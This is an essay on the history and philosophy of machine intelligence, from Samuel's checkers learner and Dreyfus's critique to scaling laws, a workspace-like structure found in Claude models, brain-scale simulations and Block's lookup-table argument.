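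Unlike Hopfield's network, which stores all its memories in the same connections, this system keeps every case intact. Someone can teach it a new case by adding it, and the distance to the nearest case indicates how far to trust the answer. But the system couldn't use patients' histories, and it couldn't work out that a dose of medicine should depend on the patient's weight, because a general relation like that is more than a resemblance between two cases. Waltz expected the best results from combining an associative memory, which proposes an answer, with an older kind of rule-based program, which checks whether the differences from past cases matter.

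### Simon's case for serial control

Both of these systems produce one answer to one question, but cooking a meal or proving a theorem takes many steps in a sensible order. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, maintained in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967) that human thinking is basically serial. He needed this premise for a theory of how motives and emotions direct attention.

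The premise is hard to state exactly, because a fast enough serial machine looks parallel to anyone who checks it only occasionally. Simon therefore measured time in tenths of a second, roughly how long the simplest reflexes take, and content in *chunks*, single familiar items such as a digit or a short word. He proposed that whatever happens in the brain in a tenth of a second affects only about seven of the chunks in memory. His evidence was that people can attend to very few things at once. Memorising a pair of nonsense syllables, for example, takes about thirty seconds, and people can do little else meanwhile.

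This is compatible with the hundred-step argument. A nerve cell can take twenty or thirty steps in a tenth of a second, and billions of cells could be working side by side throughout. Thinking would then be parallel over milliseconds and serial over seconds.

Simon also argued that a parallel system whose parts depend heavily on one another needs a coordinator, which would itself be serial. His argument would apply to machines too. Suppose two components run at the same time, each storing its results in a separate memory that the other reads. Each needs some way to tell whether the results it reads are up to date, and the more often they exchange results, the more precise their timing must be. Simon wrote that even people need a supervising program to pat their heads while rubbing their stomachs.

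Hopfield's students are a counterexample to part of this. They depend on one another completely, yet they arrive at a single coherent memory without a supervisor, each acting on whatever the meter shows at that moment. But the network then stops, and nothing in it would lead it from one memory to the next in a useful order. Simon's argument is strongest where order matters. He also didn't rule out parallel processing altogether. Someone absorbed in a task must still be able to notice a sudden danger, and he thought this noticing might run alongside the task, or that one fast processor might switch rapidly between the two.

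### A workspace inside a language model

Language models are a test of Simon's view, since they do a huge amount of work in parallel and their designers don't give them a separate coordinator. A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of layers. The calculations within a layer can run in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before it.

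Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something like a coordinator in the Claude models made by their own company, Anthropic. They took the idea from *global workspace theory*, an account of consciousness that began with the psychologist Bernard Baars. In this theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside our awareness. A person is conscious only of the small selection of information that enters a shared workspace, which all the processors can read. The workspace holds very little at once, so thoughts have to pass through it in turn.

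People can usually put their conscious thoughts into words, so Gurnee and colleagues looked for internal activity that a model could put into words. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the model's internal numbers would affect its chance of producing each token, immediately or later in the text. They averaged the effect over a thousand texts to exclude links that existed in only one context. This gave a pattern of internal activity for every token in the model's vocabulary. The *J-space* is their name for the activity that a small number of these patterns can account for.

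The J-space held the intermediate steps of silent reasoning. When a model had to work out 3<sup>2</sup> − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, 9 appeared there and then 7. While a model was reading a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the pattern for "Spanish" in its J-space with the one for "French". When asked, the model then said the passage was in French and gave the franc, instead of the peseta, as the country's currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. The model evidently used the J-space to answer questions about the language, and some other route to write in it.

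Blocking the strongest J-space patterns also affected some tasks much more than others. The model could still judge whether a review was favourable, pick the right answer from a list and find an answer in a passage. But its accuracy fell to almost zero on two-step questions, where it had to work out one fact silently to reach another. It did much better at arithmetic problems when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then read intermediate results from the text instead of holding them in the J-space.

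Anthropic's summary for general readers lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't involve the J-space. The full paper's results are more mixed. Performance on multiple-choice questions about facts was almost unaffected, but on trivia questions, where the model had to produce the answer itself, it dropped well below that of a smaller Claude model. The difference resembles the one between recognising a name and recalling it.

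The J-space also has limited capacity. At a typical point about 25 token patterns were active, but many were aspects of one idea. After reading "shark", for instance, a model also had "whale", "fish" and "ocean" active. To count separate ideas, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of unrelated words. Only about six words were present at a time across all the layers, and one or two in any single layer. The model could keep two concepts active at once, but it had trouble solving a multi-step arithmetic problem while keeping another concept active.

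*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026), a commentary on these results, describes a further experiment that comes closer to what Simon meant by control. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, by mentioning croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower. It then had to name either that country or a different one. When the experimenters removed the pattern for "France" from the early part of the workspace, the model could still name France when asked to, but when it had to name a different country, it wrongly named France about five times as often. So this part of the J-space helped the model hold back an answer that it would otherwise have given automatically.

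All this fits Simon's conclusion better than his reason for it. He argued from timing, but the layers of a language model have no timing problem, because each one starts only when the previous one has finished. The model's designers also chose to run the layers in series and to have the model write one token at a time. Training, without being designed to, produced a narrow channel that many parts of the model can read and that holds only a few ideas at once. Since a parallel system developed this channel, it is probably useful for reasoning in steps. This doesn't show that every parallel system would need one, especially since the models produced fluent text without it.

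There are reasons for caution about the finding itself. The method detects only concepts named by a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues expect it to capture only part of the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache's commentary is expert but not independent, because they developed the version of workspace theory that inspired the work and exchanged drafts and ideas for experiments with the Anthropic team before publication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an openly available model, which supports the method more than the larger claims.

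The resemblance to the brain also has limits. In the brain, signals travel round loops, which can keep a thought going for as long as a person attends to it. In a language model, signals pass through the layers once for each token, and the model can prolong its reasoning only by writing something down and reading it back. The contents of human working memory fade within seconds, but a model can look up its earlier internal states directly, however far back they are in the text, so it has less need to keep anything in mind.

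### Wiring and consciousness

According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory*, the difference between loops and layers could decide whether a machine is conscious. Most accounts that allow for conscious machines are *functionalist*, meaning that they identify a mental state with what it does, not what it is made of. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) points out that if Tononi's theory is right, functionalism about consciousness is false.

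The theory starts from axioms about what experience is like and derives from them the properties a physical system needs in order to have experience. One axiom is that consciousness exists from its own point of view. As *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) explains, this is supposed to imply that a conscious system must have causal power over itself. A quantity called Φ (phi) measures how far the whole system influences its parts while each part keeps a distinct function. A system that can't be reduced to its parts in this sense is called a *complex*, and the higher its Φ, the more conscious it is.

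Suppose a network feeds its output back into itself ten times before it answers. An engineer could replace it with a row of ten copies, each of which passes its output to the next. Gurnee and colleagues note that a network without loops can always imitate one with loops in this way if it has enough layers. The two arrangements give the same answer to every question. But in the loop, the network's activity affects the network itself, while in the row each copy can affect only the copies after it. If both were built as physical circuits, only the loop could be conscious according to Tononi's theory.

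But a language model is a program, and the theory applies to physical systems, so it has to be applied to the wiring of the chips that run the model. The same goes for a serial machine that simulates a brain. The machine would carry out all the brain's computations, very slowly, but the theory would still apply to the machine's circuits and not the brain's. Under this theory, parallel hardware could add something other than speed, but having many processors would not be enough, because the hardware's parts would also have to act on one another in the right way.

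Gurnee and colleagues accept that their results do not bear on theories of this kind, because they studied a model's computations, not its hardware. The sufficiency claim is also unaffected, unless understanding requires experience.

Dehaene and Naccache give the functionalist reply that being conscious of something just is having it in the workspace. On this view, a machine could be conscious, and details such as which cells carry the information are largely irrelevant to whether it is. They suspect that people who still feel something is missing, however much of the brain's processing a machine reproduces, believe in a soul or a life force without admitting it.

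That may be fair to critics who can't say what the missing ingredient is, but Tononi's theory specifies one and offers a way to calculate it. A better objection is that the calculation can't be checked in the case that matters most. The loop and the row would give identical answers to every question, including questions about what they felt, so no experiment based on their behaviour could show that only one was conscious. Functionalists have the same problem, because identical answers can't show that both are conscious either.

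## From heuristic programs to machines that learn

Storage and parallel hardware do nothing useful without a program. In the 1950s and 1960s, most AI researchers expected to write the programs by hand, using heuristics. Today's systems acquire most of their abilities through training. Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, combined the two approaches in an early program that played checkers.

### Samuel's checkers program

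In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, Samuel (1959) estimated that exploring every line of play in checkers to the end would involve perhaps 10<sup>40</sup> choices of move. At three choices every nanosecond, that would take 10<sup>21</sup> centuries. His IBM 704 took 1.5 milliseconds to make one move and work out the resulting board, which is about 4.5 million times slower.

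The program therefore looked only a few moves ahead and estimated how good each resulting position was. It always looked at least three moves ahead, counting both players' moves. If a capture was pending at that point, it looked further, up to twenty moves, because counting the pieces halfway through an exchange is misleading.

The estimate was a weighted sum. For each feature of the board, such as the number of pieces or the number of available moves (mobility), the program multiplied the difference between the two sides by a weight. Suppose, to simplify, that pieces have a weight of 16, mobility 4 and control of the centre 1. The program is considering two moves, and the opponent has two replies to each.

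| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Pieces | Mobility | Centre | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | first | +1 | 0 | +1 | 17 |
| X | second | −1 | +2 | +1 | −7 |
| Y | first | 0 | +2 | +3 | 11 |
| Y | second | 0 | +2 | 0 | 8 |

The best position in the table scores 17, but the program can reach it only if the opponent chooses badly. A sensible opponent would answer X with the second reply, so X is worth −7. Y guarantees at least 8 whatever the opponent does. The program therefore plays Y and takes 8 as the value of the current position.

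This is a heuristic because it both avoids nearly all of the 10<sup>40</sup> choices and can fail. The weights may be wrong, or the decisive capture may come one move after the program stops searching.

### How the program learned

Samuel tried two methods of learning. In *rote learning*, the program stored positions from its games along with their values. If a three-move look-ahead later ended at a stored position, the program used the stored value, which was already based on looking three moves further, so it had in effect looked six moves ahead. Storing the resulting value could later extend this to nine moves.

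The stored values also had to give the program what Samuel called a sense of direction. With two kings against one, nearly every line of play leads to a win eventually, so a program that scored all winning positions equally might never finish the game. Samuel reduced the size of each score slightly for every move between the current position and the one being scored, so the program chose quick wins and slow defeats. To save space, it discarded positions it had not used for a long time.

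The tape eventually held about 53,000 positions, which would take up less than a megabyte. The program now played very good openings and recognised most won and lost endings well in advance, but its middle game had hardly improved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game much better.

In his other method, *learning by generalisation*, the program adjusted its weights instead of storing positions. On each turn it compared its estimate from the previous turn with the new value it had found by looking ahead. If the new value was higher, the old estimate had been too low, so the program gave more weight to the features that had counted in its favour and less to those that had counted against it.

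Suppose that on the previous turn the program was ahead by one in mobility and behind by four in the centre, and its estimate was (4 × 1) − (1 × 4) = 0. It has now found a value of 8, so mobility pointed the right way and the centre the wrong way. For each feature, the program keeps a running record, between −1 and 1, of how reliably that feature points the right way. Early in learning, each new result moves the record a sixteenth of the way towards 1 or −1. If mobility's record was 0.40, it rises to 0.40 + 0.60/16, or 0.4375. If the centre's was 0.20, it falls to 0.20 − 1.20/16, or 0.125.

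The program then recalculates the weights. If one record is at least *n* times another, but less than *n* + 1 times, the larger record's weight is 2<sup>*n*</sup> times the other's. The ratio of the records was 2, so mobility had four times the weight of the centre. The ratio is now 3.5, so mobility has eight times the weight. If mobility keeps its weight of 4, the centre's drops from 1 to a half.

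The weight for pieces never changed, because it defined the task. Samuel noted that if he had reversed its sign, the program would have learned to play better and better "give-away" checkers, in which players try to lose their pieces.

The program practised against a copy of itself that kept the same weights throughout each game. If the program won, the copy took on its weights. If it lost three times, it set its own largest weight to zero, in case small adjustments could no longer improve its play. After 28 games it played better than average, though it still couldn't win one standard ending with two kings against one. Samuel reported that eight to ten hours of machine time were enough for a program to learn to play better than its author.

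This is good evidence against the complaint that a computer can do only what its programmer already knows how to do. But according to Burck, Samuel himself insisted that the machine used no technique unknown to people and won through perfect memory, accuracy and speed.

### Why hand-written heuristics stalled

Samuel had chosen the features himself. Besides the count of pieces, he supplied a list of 38, and the program used 16 at a time, gradually replacing those that helped least. He had found no satisfactory way for it to invent its own features. He also couldn't define some of the concepts that expert players seemed to use, so he couldn't put them on the list.

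In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel described a much stronger version that used tables instead of the weighted sum. It still could not outplay checkers masters, but he hoped that longer training would make it far better. In *Some Experiments in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1983), an epilogue written some ten years after he stopped active work, he admitted that this had not happened. Even players below master level had learned to steer the program into positions that it played very badly. He now called its learning "more a triumph of brute speed" than a sign that the method was good.

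His remedy was to get more knowledge out of the masters. They seldom knew how they reached their decisions, and asking them to justify a good move had never worked well. He thought they might find it easier to explain why the other moves were bad.

Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, had already argued that expert skill does not consist of rules. Across AI research, he saw quick success on simple tasks followed by confident forecasts and then very little progress. In 1957, for instance, Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960, the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

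Dreyfus explained the pattern by distinguishing two things chess players do. First they "zero in" on a part of the board that looks promising. Then they "count out" possible moves and replies, as a program does. One player whose thoughts Simon had recorded began by noticing that a rook was undefended. Players consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so he could hardly have found the rook by checking every piece in turn. Dreyfus argued that he had not checked them all unconsciously either, because people who could count out that quickly without being aware of it would have no reason to switch to doing it slowly and consciously.

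Dreyfus also argued that a programmer could never finish defining the terms a good heuristic needs. In chess, whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, what an exchange would uncover and who has the initiative. Some of these factors depend on which pieces are in danger. Leaving them out of the definition makes the program play crudely, but including them all makes the definition circular. Newell hoped that parallel processing would help, but Dreyfus thought it would make no difference, since the machine would still need fixed and separate definitions.

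Dreyfus considered checkers an exception because players have few legal moves and must capture when they can, so a program can play well by counting out possible moves. He denied that Samuel's program used heuristic search, apparently because he reserved that term for rules that discard unpromising moves early. By the broader definition used here, Samuel's scoring and his rules for when to stop searching were both heuristics.

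### What became of Dreyfus's criticism

In 1967 Dreyfus lost a game of chess to a program at MIT. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, checked the record and found no statement by him that computers would never play good chess, though people often say the loss refuted that claim. In 1965 he had accepted that a computer could in principle solve any problem with explicit data and rules, and chess has both. But he did classify chess as "uncomputable" in practice.

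Martin and Williams reconstruct Dreyfus's case as ruling out the alternatives one by one. A computer can't follow every line of play because there are far too many. Chess also has no known shortcut like the one for nim, a game in which players take turns removing matches from rows and a simple sum in binary arithmetic gives the winning move. The remaining option is to use heuristics that discard bad moves early. Dreyfus thought these would fail because such rules have exceptions, and much of an expert's skill is knowing when to break them.

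IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched very fast but also drew on a store of 700,000 grandmaster games, a method that isn't on this list. When it recognised a position, it gave extra credit to moves that strong players had chosen there and won with, and sometimes it played such a move without searching. Martin and Williams point out that this let the machine use the grandmasters' skill without anyone having to put that skill into words.

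They describe this as a partnership between human and machine intelligence, and present ChatGPT as another. In chess, however, the human partner has turned out to be unnecessary. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) describes AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules. Like Samuel's program, it learned by playing against itself, but it used a neural network that developed its own features instead of relying on a list like his. It beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs, while examining only about a thousandth as many positions per second. The network directed the search towards a few promising moves, which is close to what Dreyfus meant by zeroing in.

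Dreyfus was largely right about hand-written rules, but he wrongly supposed that a digital computer could have no other source of skill. A neural network on a digital computer still follows exact rules for arithmetic, but nobody has to write a definition of danger for it. Samuel had already written in 1959 that a randomly connected network, trained by reward and punishment, should lead to general-purpose learning machines. He chose a different approach because the networks people could build then were far smaller than those of animals.

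Schuering and Schmid, in *What Can Computers Do Now?*, revisit Dreyfus after the success of neural networks and observe that progress has exceeded even optimistic forecasts. Dreyfus's successors have so changed the objection. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026) accepts that neural networks escape his criticism of rules, but objects that they only calculate which words are relevant to one another, whereas things are relevant to a person because the person cares about them. This objection supports the claim that a machine's intelligence would differ from ours, but it sets no obvious limit on what such a network can do.

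### Brain-sized simulations

Samuel also doubted that anyone would copy the brain directly, and told Burck that the chance of building a reasonable copy was about the same as the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck estimated that the parts would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at five cents per cell and one cent per connection. At those prices, however, Burck's own figures of ten billion cells with a hundred connections each give a total of only about ten billion dollars.

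Engineers have since run simulations with as many cells and synapses as a brain. If size and parallel hardware were enough for intelligence, these simulations should show some sign of it.

Early brain simulations were small. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) reports that IBM's simulator C2 ran a network the size of a mouse's cortex ten times slower than real time. The network had eight million nerve cells and about fifty billion synapses. A later version, modeled on a cat's visual cortex, had 1.6 billion cells and nearly a trillion synapses. It needed 147,456 processors and ran at least several hundred times slower than real time, depending on how often the cells fired.

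In 2012 IBM used a supercomputer to simulate a network on the scale of the human brain. *Integration of nanoscale memristor synapses in neuromorphic computing architectures* (2013) gives its size as 530 billion nerve cells and 1.37 × 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, which is six times as many cells as a human brain has, but with only about 260 synapses each. The simulation ran 1,542 times slower than real time, taking nearly 26 minutes to simulate one second of activity. It drew 7.9 megawatts, or about 3,400 kilowatt-hours for that second, which is more electricity than a typical British home uses in a year. IBM was testing a design for brain-like chips at large scale and had not trained the network to do anything.

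*Neuromorphic* machines, whose circuits imitate nerve cells directly, are much faster and use much less power. The same paper describes a circuit board smaller than a sheet of office paper that modelled over a million nerve cells and billions of synapses in real time, using about three watts. But the human brain has 86,000 times as many nerve cells.

More recent simulations include more anatomy. Researchers simulated a whole mouse cortex, with nine million fairly detailed cells and 26 billion synapses, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain*, Lu and colleagues (2024) simulated 86 billion cells and 47.8 trillion synapses, arranged according to brain scans, on 14,012 graphics processors. Their model reproduced the scanner signals of a person at rest and responded to input in a visual task. Matching a scan is a modest achievement because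 scanners record the average activity of very large groups of cells.

*CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reached 100 trillion synapses, again with 86 billion cells, on 11.2 million processor cores. Communication was one of the main difficulties. The average message between parts of the machine contained only 357 bytes, while the machine's links work best with several thousand, so the program had to bundle messages. It did this well enough to keep 91 per cent of its efficiency as the model and the machine grew together. Feng and colleagues present the simulator as a tool for studying brain disorders and testing possible treatments.

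To save space, the simulator can use a fixed rule to recalculate a synapse each time it is needed instead of storing it. A synapse that a rule can reproduce holds no record of experience. The simulation therefore has as many synapses as a brain but may hold very little of the information they could carry.

So size and parallel hardware are not enough, but the sufficiency claim also requires suitable programs. It isn't surprising that these machines do so little. Scans don't show individual synapses, so most of the fine wiring is guesswork, and the simulated brains have had almost nothing to learn from. A real brain that had never received signals from the world probably wouldn't be very intelligent either.

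### Learning by prediction

Language models are the opposite case, since they are smaller than a brain but learn from an enormous amount of text.

During training, a model reads part of a text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. After "The kettle has boiled, so I'll make the", it might give "tea" 50 per cent and "coffee" 30 per cent. If the next word in the text is "tea", the training program changes every parameter slightly in the direction that makes "tea" more probable. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

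A common measure of the error, the *loss*, is the logarithm of one divided by the probability the model gave the correct token. A 50 per cent probability gives a loss of log<sub>2</sub> 2, or one bit. If the word had been "coffee", the loss would have been about 1.7 bits.

Samuel's program also learned by correcting its predictions, but it had only 16 adjustable weights, each attached to a feature from his list. A large language model has billions of parameters, and training shapes the features too. Developers now usually add a second stage, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as ones in mathematics and coding. Training then strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This is a form of *reinforcement learning*, as are AlphaZero's self-play and Samuel's weight adjustments.

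Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, worked out how the loss depends on scale. They trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N<sup>0.34</sup> + 410.7/D<sup>0.28</sup>

Here L is the average loss per token (in natural logarithms, so one unit is about 1.44 bits), N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited text. The 1.69 would remain even with an infinite network and infinite text, because nobody can predict exactly what people will write next.

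Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training a model called Chinchilla with about the same amount of computing as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters but was trained on more than four times as much text.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited text | Total predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.99 |
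| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |

The difference looks small, but Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most of the tests tried. Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

The formula also implies diminishing returns, since making a network ten times larger removes only a little over half of the loss due to its limited size. The exact constants are doubtful. *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication attempt* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) found that the published ones fitted the data poorly. Developers have since changed so much about training that the formula is now mainly of historical interest.

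Even an accurate formula of this kind would predict only average loss. A model can lower its loss a little by learning to spell better or by learning to multiply, and the average doesn't show which it has learned. The formula also leaves out the quality of the text, the later stage of reinforcement learning and the time a model spends working on a problem before it answers. It therefore can't predict at what size, if any, a model would become intelligent.

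### Better methods or more computing

Both hardware and methods have improved enormously, and the sufficiency claim would be easier to judge if we knew how much each had contributed. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, compared models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months (plausible range five to fourteen). At that rate, work that needed eight computers would two years later need only one. They concluded that growth in the amount of computing had contributed even more to performance.

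Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, questioned whether the two contributions can be separated in this way. Earlier work implied that methods had become about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. But when Gundlach's team removed individual improvements from small models to measure their effects, those improvements together accounted for less than a factor of ten. Other improvements in the literature contributed less than another factor of ten.

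Most of the rest came from replacing an older kind of network, which reads text one token after another, with the *transformer*, which processes the tokens of a training text in parallel. In experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. It was better largely because it made better use of big machines, and it might have seemed hardly worth using on the computers of 1990. Giving hardware and methods fixed shares of the credit would therefore be misleading.

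### Results in 2026

Scores on difficult tests have risen quickly. FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, and Tier 4 is its hardest level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of the problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent in September 2026. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the problems and reduced their number in the meantime, but those changes can't account for most of the increase.

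ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules and aims of unfamiliar games without instructions. People can solve all of the games. When the test launched in March, the best score among leading models was 0.5 per cent (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September, reported that the new model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software that connects any model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view.

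The model was the same in both runs, so the surrounding program made the difference. Hand-written programs still matter, although this one helped the model keep track of its work and contained no instructions on how to play.

### Whether the design is right

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton wrote that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then levels off. In the end, a more general method does better, usually some form of search or learning that keeps improving as computing becomes cheaper. Checkers and chess fit this account. The transformer does too, but people had to invent it, so Sutton's argument doesn't imply that any general method will do.

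In the 1988 issue of *Daedalus* that contained Waltz's essay, Danny Hillis, who designed the Connection Machine, considered the more radical idea that engineers might build a thinking machine without first understanding thought. This might be possible if intelligence emerges from simple connected parts, as a whirlpool emerges from the motion of water molecules that are individually nothing like a whirlpool. Hillis found the idea appealing but noticed that it gives a builder no guidance on how to connect the parts and no explanation of why the result should think.

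Hillis also proposed that human intelligence has two components: an ape's brain and the ideas it has picked up from other people. To illustrate this, he imagined apes that copied one another's songs. The songs that were easiest to copy spread, and some eventually became useful to the apes that sang them. If he was right, the brain simulations have at best the first component. Language models have a very different kind of network in place of the ape's brain, but they have absorbed a vast number of ideas from people.

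The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Yann LeCun think more computing won't fix what they see as a faulty design. Marcus has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on problems unlike those in their training and need to be combined with programs that handle explicit symbols and rules. LeCun objects to what language models learn from. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed machines that would learn, mainly by observation, to predict how the world changes and use those predictions to plan their actions.

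Quillette (2025) reported that after the disappointing release of GPT-5, people in the industry were reluctantly giving Marcus credit for his warnings. The results of 2026 make that credit look premature. A system that does well at unfamiliar games can evidently handle some problems unlike those in its training, and anyone who predicted such systems would stay near zero on tests like these was wrong.

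The criticism of the design still has some force, however. The best systems are no longer trained only to predict text, and they work with software that manages their memory and tools, so part of their success may come from the kind of change the critics wanted. They also still learn very inefficiently, since they read vastly more words than a person encounters while growing up. That comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because a child also has eyes, hands and people to talk to, but LeCun could reply that he thinks the models are missing exactly these things.

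## When stored memory amounts to understanding

With enough memory, a machine could answer questions without heuristics or training. It would need only a *lookup table*, which stores an answer for every possible input. The philosopher Ned Block used such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) to argue that giving sensible answers is not enough to make something intelligent.

### Block's machine

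Block imagined a large team of programmers who list every conversation two people could type in an hour. They keep those in which one side always responds sensibly to the other. To make the responses consistent, the programmers might always choose the one Block's Aunt Bertha would give.

An interrogator types an opening sentence, such as "Did you sleep well?" The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with this sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, perhaps "No, the neighbours had a party." The interrogator asks what they were celebrating. The machine finds the conversations that begin with these three sentences and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the whole hour.

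Block thought the machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", even though every reply it gives makes sense. If it makes a clever pun, the credit belongs to the programmer who thought of the pun. Block compared the machine to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with white in one game and black in the other. The man copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the brilliant moves he plays are all theirs.

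This complaint doesn't apply to every program. Samuel's checkers program learned to play better than he did, so he can't have thought of all its good moves in advance. Block accepted that a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have an intelligence of its own, but he couldn't say exactly what it would have that his own machine lacks, beyond a certain "richness" of processing.

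If Block is right, intelligence depends on inner organisation as well as behaviour. A reply to him, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent but argues that this is because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. If that is right, behaviour could still be the right test of intelligence.

### Why the table would not fit

The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words. Block supposed that 10<sup>15</sup> of them make sense, though he admitted the figure was arbitrary. An hour's conversation might contain a hundred such sentences, which gives 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. Block also described a smaller version that stores only one reply to each thing the interrogator might say at each point. The number of possible conversations then depends only on the interrogator's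 fifty sentences, but it is still 10<sup>750</sup>.

A machine with brain-scale memory could not store a separate reply to every possible opening sentence. Picking out one reply from 10<sup>15</sup> takes about 50 bits, so storing a reply to each of 10<sup>15</sup> possible openings would take 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> bits, about ten times the highest estimate of the brain's memory based on its synapse count.

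Block replied that his machine needs only to be logically possible. He was attacking a definition of intelligence as the capacity to give sensible answers, and one imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. But the sufficiency claim is about a machine with as much memory as a brain. If that machine could reply sensibly to whatever anyone typed, it could not be working the way Block described.

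The table would be much smaller if many openings shared a reply, but the machine would then need a way to decide which openings belong together. A crude way is to look for keywords. Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, which imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, ranked "father" above "everybody". If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it asked what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

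Block suggested combining a small table with a set of such tricks. This might do as well as most people in a long test, since people get bored, misread questions and ramble. So limited memory rules out a complete table, but a machine could still pass the test by using tricks if its interrogators were not too demanding.

### Two ways to add

Nobody can write out the rules for a good conversation, so it is hard to compare the table with an alternative. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), the computer scientist Hector Levesque avoided this difficulty by using addition instead of conversation.

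Suppose first that a machine has to add any two ten-digit numbers by looking up the answer. Each number has 10<sup>10</sup> possible values, so the table needs 10<sup>20</sup> entries. Each sum can have eleven digits and takes 35 bits, so the whole table takes 3.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> bits, about 700,000 times the highest memory estimate from the synapse count. Storing each pair in only one order would only halve this. A memory as large as that synapse estimate could barely hold a table for two seven-digit numbers.

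Levesque's main example is a list of twenty ten-digit numbers, which fits easily on one page. A table with an answer for every such list would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries. He put the number of atoms in the universe at 10<sup>100</sup>, far above the usual estimate of 10<sup>80</sup>. Even with that many atoms, each would have to hold 10<sup>100</sup> entries. A partial table would be useless. If it held 10<sup>20</sup> of the answers, the chance that it included a randomly chosen list would be one in 10<sup>180</sup>.

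A much shorter book also works. It contains a ten-by-ten table with the sum of every pair of single digits, and instructions for using it. The reader starts with the right-hand column, looks up the digits one after another, writes down the last digit of the result and carries the rest to the next column. In Levesque's version of the procedure, adding twenty ten-digit numbers takes 600 look-ups. The table takes up about 500 bits, and the instructions fill a page or two.

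Levesque argues that someone who memorised this book would really be able to add, even though the method still depends on a lookup table. To show that the size of the table isn't what matters, he imagined a person with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers. Someone who uses it repeatedly to add up a list of twenty such numbers, carrying as necessary, is also adding, in a number system with 10<sup>10</sup> digits instead of ten. But someone who uses it once, to find the sum of two numbers, is only looking up the answer, and nothing in that step would help with a longer list.

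On this account, a stored item contributes to understanding when a general procedure can combine it with others to handle new cases. Levesque concluded that nobody can fake addition beyond a very small size. But he counted as addition any method that takes the numbers apart, puts the results together, uses no outside help and extends to any list. It would be hard to get the right answers any other way, so his conclusion is partly true by definition.

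He then argued that fluent Chinese must be even harder to fake, because conversation is much more complicated than addition. This step is less convincing, because many different replies to a remark can pass as sensible, whereas a sum has only one right answer. Tricks therefore have more ways to succeed in conversation.

### Good's economy of meaning

Good had already proposed that meaning is a way to save space. People can express the same thought in many ways, and a brain that stored every wording separately would need far more memory than one that stored the thought once and connected all the wordings to it.

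The saving is greater for associations between thoughts. Suppose there are three ways to say it is raining and three ways to say someone should take an umbrella. A brain that stored wordings would need nine associations to connect the two thoughts, whereas a brain that stored meanings would need one. Good assumed a hundred wordings for each proposition, a figure he called "a pure guess". Storing meanings would then take a hundredth of the space for propositions and a ten-thousandth for the associations between them.

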